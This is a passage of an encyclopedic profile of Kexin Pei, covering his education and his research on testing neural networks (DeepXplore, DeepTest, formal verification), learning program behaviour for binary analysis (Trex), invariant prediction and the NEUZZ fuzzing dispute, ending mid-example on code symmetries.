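# Kexin Pei: career and research in machine learning and software security

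## Education, posts and collaborators

Kexin Pei is a computer scientist at the University of Chicago who applies machine learning to software security. His research mainly involves testing neural networks for errors, training models to analyze program behavior, and evaluating and using language models to find, exploit and repair software flaws. He was first author of the DeepXplore paper, which presented a method for testing neural networks and won a best paper award at the 2017 Symposium on Operating Systems Principles (SOSP). He also co-authored SWE-bench, which tests whether language models can resolve real issues reported in software projects.

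Pei told the University of Chicago's *Faculty Focus* (2025) that the research is about "building safe machine learning for safe software". The first aim is to build models that reason reliably about computer code, so that people can interpret their predictions and have formal guarantees about them. The second is to use those models to automate existing security work and to do things that earlier tools could not.

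### The basics of program analysis

Most of this work is in program analysis, which uses automatic methods to work out what a program can do, such as whether it can crash or leak data. Programmers write source code in a language such as Python or C. For languages like C, a compiler translates the source into binary code, the machine instructions that a processor runs, and usually drops the names and types that help people read the original. Router makers seldom publish all their source code, so an outsider who wants to check a router often has only the binary.

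A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use. Suppose a program reads a number from a file and copies that many bytes into a space with room for 100. If the program doesn't check the number first, a file with the number 1,000 will cause it to overwrite whatever lies next to that space in memory, and a carefully built file may let an attacker take control.

Static analysis examines a program's code without running it. In the example, a static tool would look for a check on the number and warn if it found none. It can cover parts of a program that no test reaches, but it usually has to approximate, so it may warn of errors that could never happen. Dynamic analysis observes the program as it runs. Any error it catches did occur, but a run without errors proves little about inputs that nobody tried. Fuzzing, the best-known dynamic technique for finding vulnerabilities, runs a program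 on very many generated inputs to provoke failures. In the example, one of the generated files may eventually specify too many bytes and crash the program.

### Hong Kong and Purdue

Pei earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at Hong Kong Baptist University, where Haibo Hu and Jianliang Xu advised him. His own web page lists the degree as a BS, while his University of Chicago faculty profile lists it as a BA. His earliest paper in dblp, a computer science bibliography, dates from 2014, and he wrote it with Hu, Xu and three others. Unlike his later work, it is database research, about private search in key-value stores, which file each item under a label.

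Pei turned to program analysis during a master's degree at Purdue University in Indiana, advised by Dongyan Xu, Xiangyu Zhang and Luo Si. All three advisers co-wrote two papers with Pei about attacks on computer systems. *LEAPS* (2015), with Zhongshu Gu as first author, dealt with camouflaged attacks, which look like legitimate activity, so a detector has no obviously hostile program to look for. It used statistical learning, which fits a model to examples, guided by program analysis. Nearly all of Pei's later work also combines a learned model with knowledge of how programs work.

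*HERCULE* (2016), Pei's first paper as first author, is about working out what an intruder did after an attack has caused damage. Investigators do this from logs, the records of events kept by operating systems and applications. Pei and colleagues correlated the logs in a graph, a network of linked points, and applied community discovery to it. This technique, also used to study social networks, finds groups of points that have more links to one another than to the rest. The traces of a single intrusion should form such groups, which the method uses to reconstruct the "attack story" of the paper's title.

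The third Purdue-era paper dealt with ordinary source code rather than attacks. A type is the kind of value that a variable holds, such as a number or a piece of text. Python does not require programmers to declare types, which makes code quicker to write but harder to analyse. For example, a static tool cannot determine from the expression `a + b` alone whether the program will add two numbers or join two pieces of text. Zhaogui Xu, Zhang, Pei and two co-authors (2016) inferred the missing types as probabilities, partly from the natural language in a program, which is mostly in its comments and the names that programmers choose. A variable named `count` probably holds a number, though Python's rules do not guarantee it.

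That paper won the Distinguished Artifact Award at the 2016 Symposium on the Foundations of Software Engineering. An artifact here is the software and data that researchers supply with a paper so others can examine and reuse them.

### Columbia

Pei earned his PhD at Columbia University, where Suman Jana and Junfeng Yang advised him. Jana and Yang have each co-authored twelve papers on his publication list, some of them published after he moved to Chicago. Pei also names Baishakhi Ray as a close collaborator during his PhD. He and Ray have co-authored seven papers, the first in 2018 and the latest in 2025. Both are listed as contributors to the ARiSE Lab's *Code Security and Vulnerability Detection* project, which includes fuzzing with learned models and analyzing binary code.

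Pei's first paper with Jana was *HVLearn* (2017), by Suphannee Sivakorn, George Argyros, Pei, Angelos Keromytis and Jana. When a web browser or other program opens a secure connection, the website presents a certificate, a signed document listing the names of the sites it is valid for. The program must confirm that one of those names matches the site the user asked for. This is easy to get wrong, partly because a certificate may contain a wildcard that stands for many names. If a program accepts a name it should refuse, the holder of a certificate for one site can pose as another. *HVLearn* automated the analysis of these checks and treated each implementation as a black box, examining its responses to inputs without needing its code. *DeepXplore*, later the same year, applied automated testing to neural networks and also examined their internal workings.

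Attack detection, log forensics, type inference and certificate checks seem to have little in common, and that variety helps explain why Pei came to emphasise learning. In *Robust and Generalizable Learning for Analyzing and Securing Software* (2023), a talk he gave at Chicago while still a doctoral candidate, Pei argued that traditional program analysis depends on rules that experts write by hand for one task at a time. Adapting those rules to another application takes a good deal of manual work. The same source code can also produce quite different machine instructions depending on the compiler, the target processor and the optimisation level, so a rule that matches a pattern in one version may miss it in another. A model that learned its rules from examples could, in principle, spare experts much of this work.

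Pei told the Chicago audience that existing machine learning models tended to pick up spurious features and fit one task too closely, without learning what the code does. *Analyzing and Securing Software via Robust and Generalizable Learning* (Pei, 2023), a poster from October of that year, illustrated the problem with two short pieces of code. Both go through a list, compare neighbouring items and swap any pair that is out of order, which is the core of a simple sorting method. The only difference is that the list is named `array` in one and `ttypes` in the other. A model that predicts what code is for labelled the first "sort", with 98.54% confidence, and the second "contains", the usual name for a function that checks whether an item is in a list, with 99.97% confidence.

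Renaming a variable consistently doesn't change how a program runs, so the second answer is wrong, yet the model had more confidence in it than in the right one. A single example chosen to make a point can't show how often such failures happen, but it does show how the model failed here. The model relied so heavily on a name that its answer did not reflect the instructions, whereas in the 2016 work on Python, names were useful evidence about types. Pei responded by training models on what programs do as they run.

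Pei has described combining machine learning and program analysis as bringing together two schools of thought that had little contact. In the 2025 interview with the University of Chicago, he contrasted connectionism, the tradition of neural networks, with symbolism, which uses explicit symbols and rules. Neural networks learn from examples and handle messy input well, but they offer no proof that an answer is right. Symbolic methods can sometimes provide that proof, but they require the manual work that Pei complained about in 2023. Pei said the combination was "unusual" when he began and had since become popular with the arrival of language models for code such as GitHub Copilot.

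### Microsoft and Google

Pei did two research internships while at Columbia. In 2018 he worked in the RiSE group at Microsoft Research in Redmond, Washington, with Madan Musuvathi, Todd Mytkowicz and Saeed Maleki. In 2022 he worked at Google in Mountain View, California, with Charles Sutton, David Bieber, Kensen Shi, Pengcheng Yin and Henryk Michalewski on program analysis tools built on large language models.

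Sources differ on which part of Google Pei interned in. The biography for Pei's February 2023 talk lists Google Brain, Pei's current web page lists Google DeepMind, and a University of Chicago notice about new faculty lists "Google Brain/DeepMind". The most likely explanation is that Google merged its Brain team with DeepMind in 2023, after the internship, so people who had worked at Brain could reasonably use the merged organisation's name.

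It is unclear how long Pei worked with DeepMind's Learning for Code team. In January 2025, the University of Chicago, where he was already on the faculty, wrote that he "works with" the team. The only Google role on his own list of outside posts is the 2022 internship.

### Chicago

Pei was still presenting work under a Columbia affiliation in October 2023. In 2024 he became a Neubauer Family Assistant Professor, a named junior professorship, in the University of Chicago's Department of Computer Science. The university reported at the time that Pei considered bridging machine learning and program analysis his biggest accomplishment.

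His first course there was Advanced Operating Systems, which he taught in autumn 2024 and again in winter 2026. He taught an undergraduate course on software construction in spring 2025. He also taught a graduate seminar on machine learning for programming, the course closest to his research, in the winters of 2025 and 2026.

By 2026 the group had three doctoral students: Jie Zhu, Weichen Li and Jun Yang. Pei advises Yang jointly with Shan Lu. Each student was first author of a paper at a major conference that year, Zhu on fuzzing that targets a chosen part of a program, Li on how models represent code, and Yang on repairing computer-checked proofs about software. The rest of the group consisted of three master's students and four undergraduates. Pei also lists visiting students from Northwestern University, the University of Maryland and National Taiwan University.

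According to the University of Chicago, one of the doctoral students in Pei's group earlier completed a master's degree at Columbia under Junfeng Yang, who also advised Pei. Xiangyu Zhang, who advised Pei at Purdue and worked on *LEAPS* in 2015, also co-wrote a 2026 paper with him about how the design of software tools affects the behaviour of coding agents, which are language models that carry out programming tasks.

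Pei co-chaired the programme of the Deep Learning Security and Privacy Workshop in 2025 and that of a workshop on large language models for code in 2026. He has also served on programme committees, the panels of researchers who decide which papers a conference accepts. In 2026 he was on the committees of three leading security conferences (the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, USENIX Security and the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security), the International Conference on Software Engineering, and SOSP, which had honoured DeepXplore in 2017. He is due to serve on the software engineering conference's committee again in 2027.

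## DeepXplore: testing neural networks for errors

DeepXplore is a method for finding inputs that a neural network gets wrong, without anyone labelling those inputs first. Pei developed it at Columbia with Yang, Jana and Yinzhi Cao of Lehigh University.

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results, and passes the sum through a simple function to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the known answers for a large set of examples. Programmers don't write the rules that the network follows, so they can't read those rules to find mistakes.

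### The problem in 2017

Developers usually tested a network on labelled examples that they had kept out of training. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) describes two weaknesses in this method. Labelling takes a lot of human work, and some examples are hard even for experts to label. A security professional, for instance, will struggle to tell whether a program is malicious without running it. Ordinary test data also contains few rare situations. The paper cites a Tesla that crashed on autopilot after the system failed to recognise a white trailer against a bright sky, a case missing from the company's tests.

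Researchers could already make neural networks fail with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the network's answer. The alterations had to stay tiny because a larger one might change the correct answer, which a person would then have to check.

Code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, didn't help either, because a network runs much the same code for every input and only the numbers passing through it differ. Ten randomly chosen inputs reached 100% code coverage on every network that Pei and colleagues studied.

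### Neuron coverage

Their alternative was to count neurons. A neuron is active on an input if its output exceeds a chosen threshold, *t*. The neuron coverage of a set of tests *T* is the share of all neurons *N* that at least one test activates:

NCov(T) = (number of neurons n with out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T) ÷ (number of neurons in N)

In the paper's example, a picture of a red car activates five of the eight neurons in a small network. With a threshold of 0, the coverage is 5/8. If a second picture activated two of the other three neurons, the coverage of the two together would be 7/8.

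The formula for neuron coverage printed in 2017 mistakenly uses the "for all" symbol. Read literally, it counts only the neurons that every test input activates, so adding tests could never raise the score. The paper's text instead counts a neuron if at least one test activates it. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues reprinted the "for all" version in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), but Usman, Sun and colleagues give the intended definition in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022).

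The coverage score depends heavily on the threshold. Usman and colleagues tested LeNet-1, a small digit-recognition network, on its standard test set and got 100% coverage with a threshold of 0 but 23.81% with a threshold of 0.75.

To support the metric, Pei and colleagues compared pairs of handwritten digits on a network of 268 neurons. Two images of the same digit had an average of 74.2 active neurons in common, compared with 45.9 for images of different digits, so different kinds of input do tend to activate different neurons. The comparison did not test whether activating more neurons uncovers more errors, which later became the main dispute about the paper.

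### How the search works

DeepXplore avoids the need for labels by using differential testing, which gives the same input to several systems built for the same task and treats disagreement as a sign of error. Programmers had already used this method on C compilers and on certificate checks like those in *HVLearn*. If one driving network steers left and two others steer right on the same unlabeled image, at least one of them is probably wrong.

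The search starts from a seed, an unlabelled input that all the networks put in the same class, such as "car". DeepXplore picks one network at random and tries to alter the seed so that this network abandons the class while the others keep it. It also picks a neuron that no test has yet activated and tries to raise its output. A single objective combines these aims:

objective = (the other networks' confidence in the class, added together) − λ1 × (the chosen network's confidence in the class) + λ2 × (the inactive neuron's output)

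A larger λ1 puts more weight on changing the chosen network's answer, and a larger λ2 puts more weight on coverage.

DeepXplore then computes the gradient of the objective, which gives the rate at which the objective would rise for each pixel if that pixel's value increased. Training uses gradients to change a network's weights, but DeepXplore keeps the weights fixed and changes the input by gradient ascent, adding a small multiple of the gradient at each step.

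Without constraints, the procedure could produce images that no camera would take, so DeepXplore first modifies the gradient to satisfy a set of constraints. For images, it can make every pixel lighter or darker by the same amount, cover one small rectangle, or add several tiny black patches that imitate dirt on a lens. For Android apps, it can add entries to the manifest, the file that declares an app's components and permissions, but it cannot delete entries or change the app's code.

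Here is one step with invented numbers. Networks A, B and C all classify an image as a car rather than a face, and DeepXplore has chosen C. Only the image's brightness may change, with λ1 set to 1 and λ2 set to 0.1.

| Quantity | Seed image | One step darker |
|---|---|---|
| A's confidence in "car" | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| B's confidence in "car" | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| C's confidence in "car" | 0.80 | 0.74 |
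| Output of the inactive neuron | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Objective | 0.96 | 1.01 |

The objective starts at 0.90 + 0.85 − 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.96. Darkening the image raises it, mainly because C's confidence falls faster than A's and B's, so the search darkens the image. If the confidences kept falling at the same rates, C's would reach 0.44 after six steps and C would switch its label to "face", while A and B, at 0.84 and 0.79, would still label the image "car".

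At that point DeepXplore stops the search, saves the image as a test and records which neurons that image activated. It then moves on to the next seed and continues until it reaches a target level of coverage.

### What the experiments found

Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks, three for each of five datasets, with 132,057 neurons in all. In each run they drew 2,000 random seeds from the test data. The table shows how many inputs produced a disagreement for each network.

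| Dataset | Task | Differences found, by network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Recognising handwritten digits | 1,073; 1,968; 827 |
| ImageNet | Classifying photographs | 1,969; 1,976; 1,996 |
| Udacity driving data | Predicting steering angles | 1,720; 1,866; 1,930 |
| Contagio/VirusTotal | Detecting malicious PDF files | 1,103; 789; 1,253 |
| Drebin | Detecting malicious Android apps | 2,000; 2,000; 2,000 |

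In one case, a driving network correctly turned left when shown a photograph of a road but turned right, into the guardrail, when shown a slightly darker copy. In another, a detector classified a malicious Android app as harmless after DeepXplore added entries to the app's manifest, including a permission to make phone calls. According to the paper, DeepXplore took less than a second on average to generate a test that exposed an error on a laptop, although finding the first input on which the Android detectors disagreed took about six seconds or more.

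For the same number of inputs, DeepXplore covered 34.4% more neurons on average than randomly chosen inputs and 33.2% more than adversarial ones. DeepXplore was designed to increase coverage, so this shows that its search works as intended but not that its tests are better.

The retraining experiment is more direct evidence that the method is useful. Pei and colleagues added 100 of the generated images to the 60,000 training images for three digit-recognition networks, labeling each new image with the networks' majority answer. Accuracy improved by 1–3% more than when they added the same number of random or adversarial images. This is a modest gain on an easy task, and it relies on the majority being right.

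The researchers also used DeepXplore to look for corrupted training data. They relabelled 30% of the nines in a digit dataset as ones, then trained one network on the corrupted data and another on the original. DeepXplore generated images that the clean network classified as nine and the corrupted network classified as one. The researchers then searched for the training images most similar to these and identified 95.6% of the mislabelled nines. The method needed a network trained on clean data for comparison, which a real victim might not have.

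In another experiment, Pei and colleagues measured the effect of rewarding coverage by running DeepXplore on MNIST three times with the reward off (λ2 = 0) and three times with it on (λ2 = 1). The reward raised their measure of diversity from 237.9 to 283.3, from 194.6 to 253.2 and from 170.8 to 182.7, and raised coverage by little more than one percentage point. But the number of differences found fell each time, from 871 to 776, from 789 to 680 and from 734 to 658.

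Pei and colleagues considered this a good trade-off because many of the extra differences might be minor variations on a single underlying fault. That is reasonable, but they measured "diversity" as the average distance between each generated image and its seed, so a set of images that had all changed a lot in the same way would also score highly.

### Limits of comparing networks

Differential testing needs at least two networks for the same task, and they can't be too alike. Pei and colleagues compared LeNet-1 with variants of itself. When the training sets differed by 10,000 images, the search took 257 steps on average to find a disagreement. When they differed by 100 images, it took 616, and when they differed by only one, it found none within 1,000 steps.

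DeepXplore also can't detect a mistake that all the networks make. Pei and his coauthors thought such mistakes unlikely because developers mostly build and train their networks independently. In their own experiments, however, the three networks for each task learned from the same dataset, so a gap in the data could have caused the same mistake in all of them. DeepXplore also can't guarantee that it has found every error.

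### Does neuron coverage measure test quality?

Software engineers proposed many refinements to neuron coverage. Some divide each neuron's range of outputs into sections and count how many the tests reach, while others look at the most active neurons in each layer. From 2019, several groups tested the assumption behind all of these metrics, that tests with higher coverage are better.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 25 networks, attacked each with three kinds of adversarial example and retrained it on the results, giving 100 networks in total. They compared coverage with robustness, meaning how well a network keeps its answer when someone slightly alters the input. Neuron coverage had a correlation of −0.16 to −0.29 (on a scale from −1 to 1) with one robustness score and no significant correlation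 with another. Retraining on tests that raised coverage did not reliably make networks more robust.

Dong and colleagues suggest a reason. When a test reveals a bug in ordinary software, a programmer fixes it and the program gets better. But retraining a neural network adjusts weights throughout the network and may change it in ways nobody intended.

Harel-Canada and colleagues modified two standard attacks to increase neuron coverage (NC) and generated 2,095 test suites, with more than 200,000 images in total. Only 2 of their 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and defects found, and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to come with less natural images. They "do not claim that NC is useless", only that it is a poor goal for generating tests.

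The way they raised coverage may explain some of that negative result. As they gave coverage more weight, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 65% to 35%, perhaps because the search was directed less at causing errors. The same trade-off is built into DeepXplore, though, as its own MNIST experiment shows.

Xiangyu Zhang, one of Pei's former advisers, was among the critics. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020), Yan, Tao, Zhang and colleagues added training images in ten batches chosen to increase coverage. Coverage grew, but robustness did not steadily improve. Retraining a network on coverage-guided examples protected it against more examples of that kind but not against a standard gradient-based attack, and training against that attack gave no protection from coverage-guided examples.

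Yan and colleagues also object that coverage-guided methods change images visibly, which they compare to giving a program input it was never meant to handle. How serious this is depends on the purpose of the test. DeepXplore makes visible changes deliberately, because car cameras encounter shadows and their lenses get dirty. But its constraints don't ensure that a person could still recognise a darkened image.

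A replication two years later, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), largely supported Yan and colleagues. It found that gradient-based methods exposed more failures and that examples that raised coverage were no better for retraining. But training on gradient-based examples did not repair the failures that coverage-driven methods had found, so the two approaches seem to expose different weaknesses. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020), however, reached some favourable conclusions about coverage metrics.

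The latest paper in the dispute, *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026), mainly criticises NLC, a 2023 alternative to neuron coverage that measures how neurons' outputs vary together and has no threshold. Adding tests can lower an NLC score, and the fix its designers proposed makes the score depend on the order of the tests. Neuron coverage has neither problem, because a neuron that one test has activated stays covered.

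Kim and colleagues nevertheless argue that coverage differs from the ability to find faults, since a few well-chosen edge cases can reveal many faults while covering little. They also point out that studies have mostly counted adversarial examples as faults, leaving out ordinary inputs that a network gets wrong and errors developers made in building it. The case against neuron coverage is therefore strongest for adversarial robustness and less settled for other kinds of error.

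The DeepXplore paper gives reason to doubt that high neuron coverage means thorough testing. The complete PDF test set already reached 100% neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75. Starting from seeds in that set, DeepXplore still found 789 to 1,253 new inputs per network that caused disagreements.

DeepXplore can search for disagreements without the coverage metric. With the coverage reward switched off, it still needs no labels, makes realistic kinds of change and, on MNIST, finds more differences than with the reward on. This fits the argument of *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) that the errors credited to high coverage more likely come from the adversarial search itself. If so, the 34.4% and 33.2% coverage gains matter much less than they seemed to in 2017, but the thousands of disagreements are still useful evidence of errors.

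### Awards and press

*DeepXplore* won a best paper award at an operating systems conference, a sign that systems researchers had begun to treat the reliability of neural networks as their problem too. *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main professional society for computing, published a version of the paper in November 2019.

Columbia's page on *DeepXplore* lists coverage in outlets including *Scientific American*, *IEEE Spectrum* and *Newsweek*. The *Newsweek* headline suggested that scientists might have found a way to stop AI "from Becoming Racist and Sexist". The experiments covered digits, photographs, steering, PDF files and Android apps, but did not test for racism or sexism.

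### DeepTest and formal proofs

In 2018 Pei co-wrote DeepTest with Yuchi Tian, Jana and Baishakhi Ray. It tests driving networks without comparing them to a second network. DeepTest uses metamorphic relations, which are rules about how an output should respond when the input changes. For example, slightly blurring a photograph should leave the steering angle about the same, whatever the correct angle is. If the angle changes sharply, the network has probably made an error.

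DeepTest still used neuron coverage as a guide. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes DeepTest's method as a greedy search, which keeps whatever helps at each step, combined with image transformations that increase coverage. According to Harel-Canada and colleagues, DeepTest provided early evidence that coverage correlates with finding defects, but their own larger experiment mostly failed to confirm this.

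Testing cannot rule out errors on inputs that were not tested. Formal verification addresses this limit by trying to prove that a network's output stays within safe bounds for every input in a given range. In 2018 Shiqi Wang, Pei, Justin Whitehouse, Yang and Jana published two systems for this, ReluVal and its successor, Neurify.

The simplest way to get such a proof is to carry the lowest and highest possible values through the network, one neuron at a time. This is sound, but it often gives a range that is far too wide. Suppose an input x lies between 1 and 3, one neuron computes 2x, another computes x, and the output is the first minus the second:

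- Plain intervals: 2x lies between 2 and 6 and x between 1 and 3, so the output lies between 2 − 3 = −1 and 6 − 1 = 5.
- Symbolic intervals: the output is 2x − x = x, so it lies between 1 and 3.

The plain method allows 2x to be at its lowest while x is at its highest, which can't happen. If safety requires a positive output, plain intervals can't prove that this network is safe, but symbolic intervals can.

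Real networks are harder because many of their neurons use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. If a neuron's input could be positive or negative, no single linear formula describes its output. ReluVal then uses numerical bounds for that neuron. If the result is too loose, it splits the input range into smaller pieces and tries again. Neurify instead encloses the neuron's output between two straight lines, which preserves more of its relationship to the input. A successful proof covers every input in the chosen range, including those no tester would have thought to try, but only for the property that someone has written down.

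## Teaching models how programs behave

A change that shouldn't matter can alter the output of a neural network that analyses code, much as it did for the driving networks in DeepXplore. In his 2023 lecture at Chicago, Pei said such networks learn spurious patterns because they are usually trained on code only as text, or as trees and graphs built from the text. Their predictions fail when a compiler or an attacker changes those patterns without changing what the code does.

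Pei's example was two ways to set `eax`, a register (one of a processor's small internal stores), to 22, which machine code writes as 0x16:

| Version A | `eax` afterwards | Version B | `eax` afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| `mov eax, 0` | 0 | `xor eax, eax` | 0 |
| `add eax, 0x16` | 22 | `sub eax, -0x16` | 22 |

The `mov` instruction copies 0 into the register, and `xor` of any value with itself also gives 0. Adding 22 is the same as subtracting −22. A chatbot quoted in the lecture explained version A correctly but wrongly said that version B sets the register to −22, so it judged the two versions different.

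Mistakes like this matter when an analyst searches a router's software for a function (a self-contained piece of a program) with a known flaw, because the router's maker may have compiled the function for a different processor or with different settings. Running each function would show what it does, but at one second per function, the rate Pei assumed, a million functions would take more than 11 days.

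### Trex: learning from execution

*Trex* (Pei, Xuan and colleagues, 2020) trains a model to recognise binary functions that do the same thing. The method runs code during training so that the model can later compare functions without running them.

Finding an input that makes a program reach a particular function can be very hard, so Trex loads the function on its own into an emulator, software that imitates a processor, and fills the registers with random values. If the function reads from memory, Trex supplies random values there too. It goes through the instructions in order and skips jumps and calls that would take it elsewhere. It runs each function three times with different random values and records an execution trace each time.

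The lecture included a short trace, with the value of the register `ecx` before each instruction:

| Instruction | `ecx` before it runs |
|---|---|
| `sub ecx, 1` | 2 |
| `add ecx, 3` | 1 |
| `jmp ecx` | 4 |

Trex then hides random parts of the code and the trace, and trains the model to fill them in. If it hides the word `add`, the model has to find the operation that turns 1 and 3 into 4. If it hides the 1, the model has to work out 2 − 1 or 4 − 3. Nobody needs to label the data, because the hidden parts are the right answers.

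Random starting values can put a function into states that would never occur in the real program. Earlier tools that directly compared traces from such runs often made false matches. For example, two unrelated functions might both reject the random input and run similar error-handling code. Trex is less prone to this problem because it uses the traces only to learn what instructions do, and an instruction such as `add` works the same way on unrealistic values.

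The last stage is fine-tuning, which means further training on a specific task. The model receives pairs of functions, some compiled from the same source code and some not. It learns to turn each function into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that similar functions have similar embeddings. At this stage its input contains only the code, with placeholders where the trace values were, so an analyst can compare functions without running them.

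### How well Trex worked

Pei and colleagues used 1,472,066 functions from 13 open-source projects, compiled for four kinds of processor. They also varied the compiler's optimisation level, which controls how much it rewrites code for speed, and applied five kinds of obfuscation, which deliberately makes code harder to read. With all these differences mixed together, Trex rated a matching pair of functions as more similar than a non-matching pair about 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

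The table compares Trex with Asm2Vec, an earlier tool that learned from code alone. Each score is the share of functions for which the top-ranked candidate was correct.

| Difference between the two versions | Trex | Asm2Vec |
|---|---|---|
| High and highest optimisation | 0.957 | 0.939 |
| No optimisation and highest optimisation | 0.907 | 0.803 |
| Several obfuscations combined | 0.930 | 0.814 |

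Trex's lead grew as the two versions looked less alike, which Pei's thesis predicts. The comparison with Asm2Vec is imperfect, though, because Pei and colleagues relied on its published scores. The only copy they could find, written by a third party, performed far below those scores. They did run SAFE, another earlier tool, and Trex beat it by 7.3% on average at matching functions compiled for different processors.

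Removing the traces and keeping everything else is a better test of the thesis. Trex's score fell by 7.2% without the traces and by 15.7% without any of the fill-in-the-blank training. So the traces helped, but the model gained about as much from filling in blanks in ordinary code.

### The firmware search

Pei and colleagues also tried Trex on the firmware (built-in software) of 180 products, including routers, smart cameras and solar panels. They compiled functions with known vulnerabilities, mostly from the encryption library OpenSSL, searched the firmware for similar functions, and checked the ten closest matches by hand.

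The preprint and the lecture both give 16 known vulnerabilities, found across four devices. The later journal version, *Learning Approximate Execution Semantics from Traces for Binary Function Similarity*, by Pei, Xuan and colleagues, lists 14. All 14 were in devices from Ubiquiti, TP-Link and Linksys, and six of them were also in a Netgear router. Trex found old flaws that the device makers had failed to patch, not new kinds of error. The researchers also used version numbers left in the firmware to help confirm the matches. A search for those numbers might have pointed to the flaws without Trex. Trex is more useful when a maker has removed the version numbers.

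According to the lecture, searching 1.4 million functions took 6.3 seconds. That probably excludes the time to compute the embeddings, which is done only once per function. The papers measure this step instead, and report that Trex was up to eight times faster at it than SAFE and another tool, Gemini.

Trex's error rate in searching the Netgear router's firmware was, on average, 24.3% lower than SAFE's in the preprint but only about 5.5% lower in the journal version. The journal version also cites an outside comparison by Marcelli, Graziano and colleagues (2022), *How Machine Learning Is Solving the Binary Function Similarity Problem*, in which Trex came second at finding vulnerabilities. The top-ranked method has to compare functions pair by pair, which makes it slow on large collections.

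Trex can still fail to match functions that do the same job in different ways. It is trained to treat two functions as similar only if they come from the same source code, but two sorting methods can give identical results through different steps.

### Other uses, and unfamiliar numbers

Pei and colleagues reused the method for other kinds of binary analysis. StateFormer (2021) learns from traces of ordinary execution and then predicts the types that compilation removed, such as whether a value is a whole number or a memory address. NeuDep (2022) predicts whether two instructions may use the same place in memory, which an analyst needs to know to follow data through a program. According to the lecture, StateFormer improved on earlier tools by 13% and NeuDep by up to 118%.

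Pei also showed the audience a limit of this kind of training. The model correctly filled in a hidden value in a short piece of arithmetic with small numbers, and did so with near certainty. When Pei replaced a starting value with a much larger one, the model's best guess was wrong and its confidence was low. Subtraction works the same way on large and small numbers, so the model had not learned it as a general rule. The journal paper accordingly claims only that the model has "approximate" knowledge of how code runs, and describes proving that a model has exact knowledge as an open problem.

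### Predicting program invariants

A program invariant is a condition that holds every time a program reaches a given point. Pei used a loop like this one in the lecture:

```
i = 0
while i < n:
    i = i + 1
```

If n is a non-negative whole number, `i <= n` is an invariant at the start of each pass. i starts at 0, and the loop adds 1 to it only when it is less than n, so i never exceeds n. When the loop stops, i is no longer less than n, so it must equal n. If the next line wrote to entry i of a list whose n entries are numbered from 0, we could tell from the invariant that the program writes past the end.

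The usual tools find invariants by dynamic analysis. They run the program several times, record the values and keep the conditions that never fail. With too few runs, they also keep conditions that held only by chance. If every run used n = 5, for example, a tool might report `n == 5` as an invariant.

In *Can Large Language Models Reason About Program Invariants?* (2023), Pei, Bieber and colleagues took language models trained on source code and fine-tuned them to predict invariants without running the program. The models did best with a "scratchpad", in which they write down invariants one after another as they work through the program. These invariants were comparable in quality to those from a dynamic analysis tool given five traces.

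This is useful when a program is hard to run, but five traces is a fairly low standard to beat. A predicted invariant may also be false. For the loop above, a model might propose `i < n`, which looks plausible but fails when `i` reaches `n`. A person or another program still has to check each prediction, for instance with the argument used above for `i <= n`.

### NEUZZ and the dispute over its results

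Fuzzing has a check of this kind built in, because a fuzzer runs the real program on every input it generates. A bad guess by a model wastes time but can't produce a false crash. *NEUZZ* (She, Pei and colleagues, 2018) uses a neural network to make those guesses. Standard fuzzers such as AFL change inputs at random and keep the ones that reach new code. They can't follow a gradient the way DeepXplore does, because programs change behaviour abruptly. For example, an input of 99 may take one branch and 100 another. NEUZZ trains a small network to predict which branches an input will take. The network's output changes smoothly, so its gradient can be used to find the input bytes most worth changing. She and colleagues reported that, in 24-hour runs on ten programs, NEUZZ found 31 new bugs that ten other fuzzers missed and reached three times their edge coverage (the number of different jumps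 between blocks of code that the inputs trigger).

In *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing*, Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller (2023) concluded that the original performance claims "do not hold". They ran each fuzzer 30 times on 23 programs, and AFL reached more code than NEUZZ on 20 of them. They also found that NEUZZ's network learns only about branches that earlier inputs have taken, so the fuzzer cannot aim at new ones and reaches them mostly by luck.

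The NEUZZ team replied that the test was broken. She, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *When Revisiting is Wrong! Rebuttal*, reported that a missing line of code had left NEUZZ in a slow mode while its rivals ran in a fast one, which can be 10 or 20 times quicker. They also found a bug that crashed NEUZZ early, unsuitable training data and a folder of results that the evaluators had not counted. After fixing these problems they ran NEUZZ and AFL on four programs:

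| Program | NEUZZ edge coverage | AFL edge coverage | NEUZZ's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| bloaty | 5,626 | 5,092 | 10% |
| curl | 9,086 | 8,878 | 2% |
| freetype | 8,267 | 6,157 | 34% |
| libxml | 8,433 | 6,619 | 27% |

If the reply is right about the bugs, the 20-to-3 result is weak evidence about NEUZZ. But the new leads are far smaller than the threefold gain of 2018, and four programs are a small sample. The rerun also leaves out AFL++, AFL's stronger successor, which had the best coverage of any fuzzer in the 2023 study. Fixing the bugs also doesn't address the objection that NEUZZ can't target branches it has never seen.

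### Guarantees from code symmetries

Trex and NEUZZ learn behaviour from examples, so neither comes with a guarantee. In *Exploiting Code Symmetries for Learning Program Semantics*, Pei, Li and colleagues (2023) built a guarantee for one kind of code change into the network itself. The paper was a spotlight at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning.

A code symmetry is a change to a program that leaves its results the same for every input. Here is an example from Pei's lecture:

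```
1: x = 5
2: y = 6
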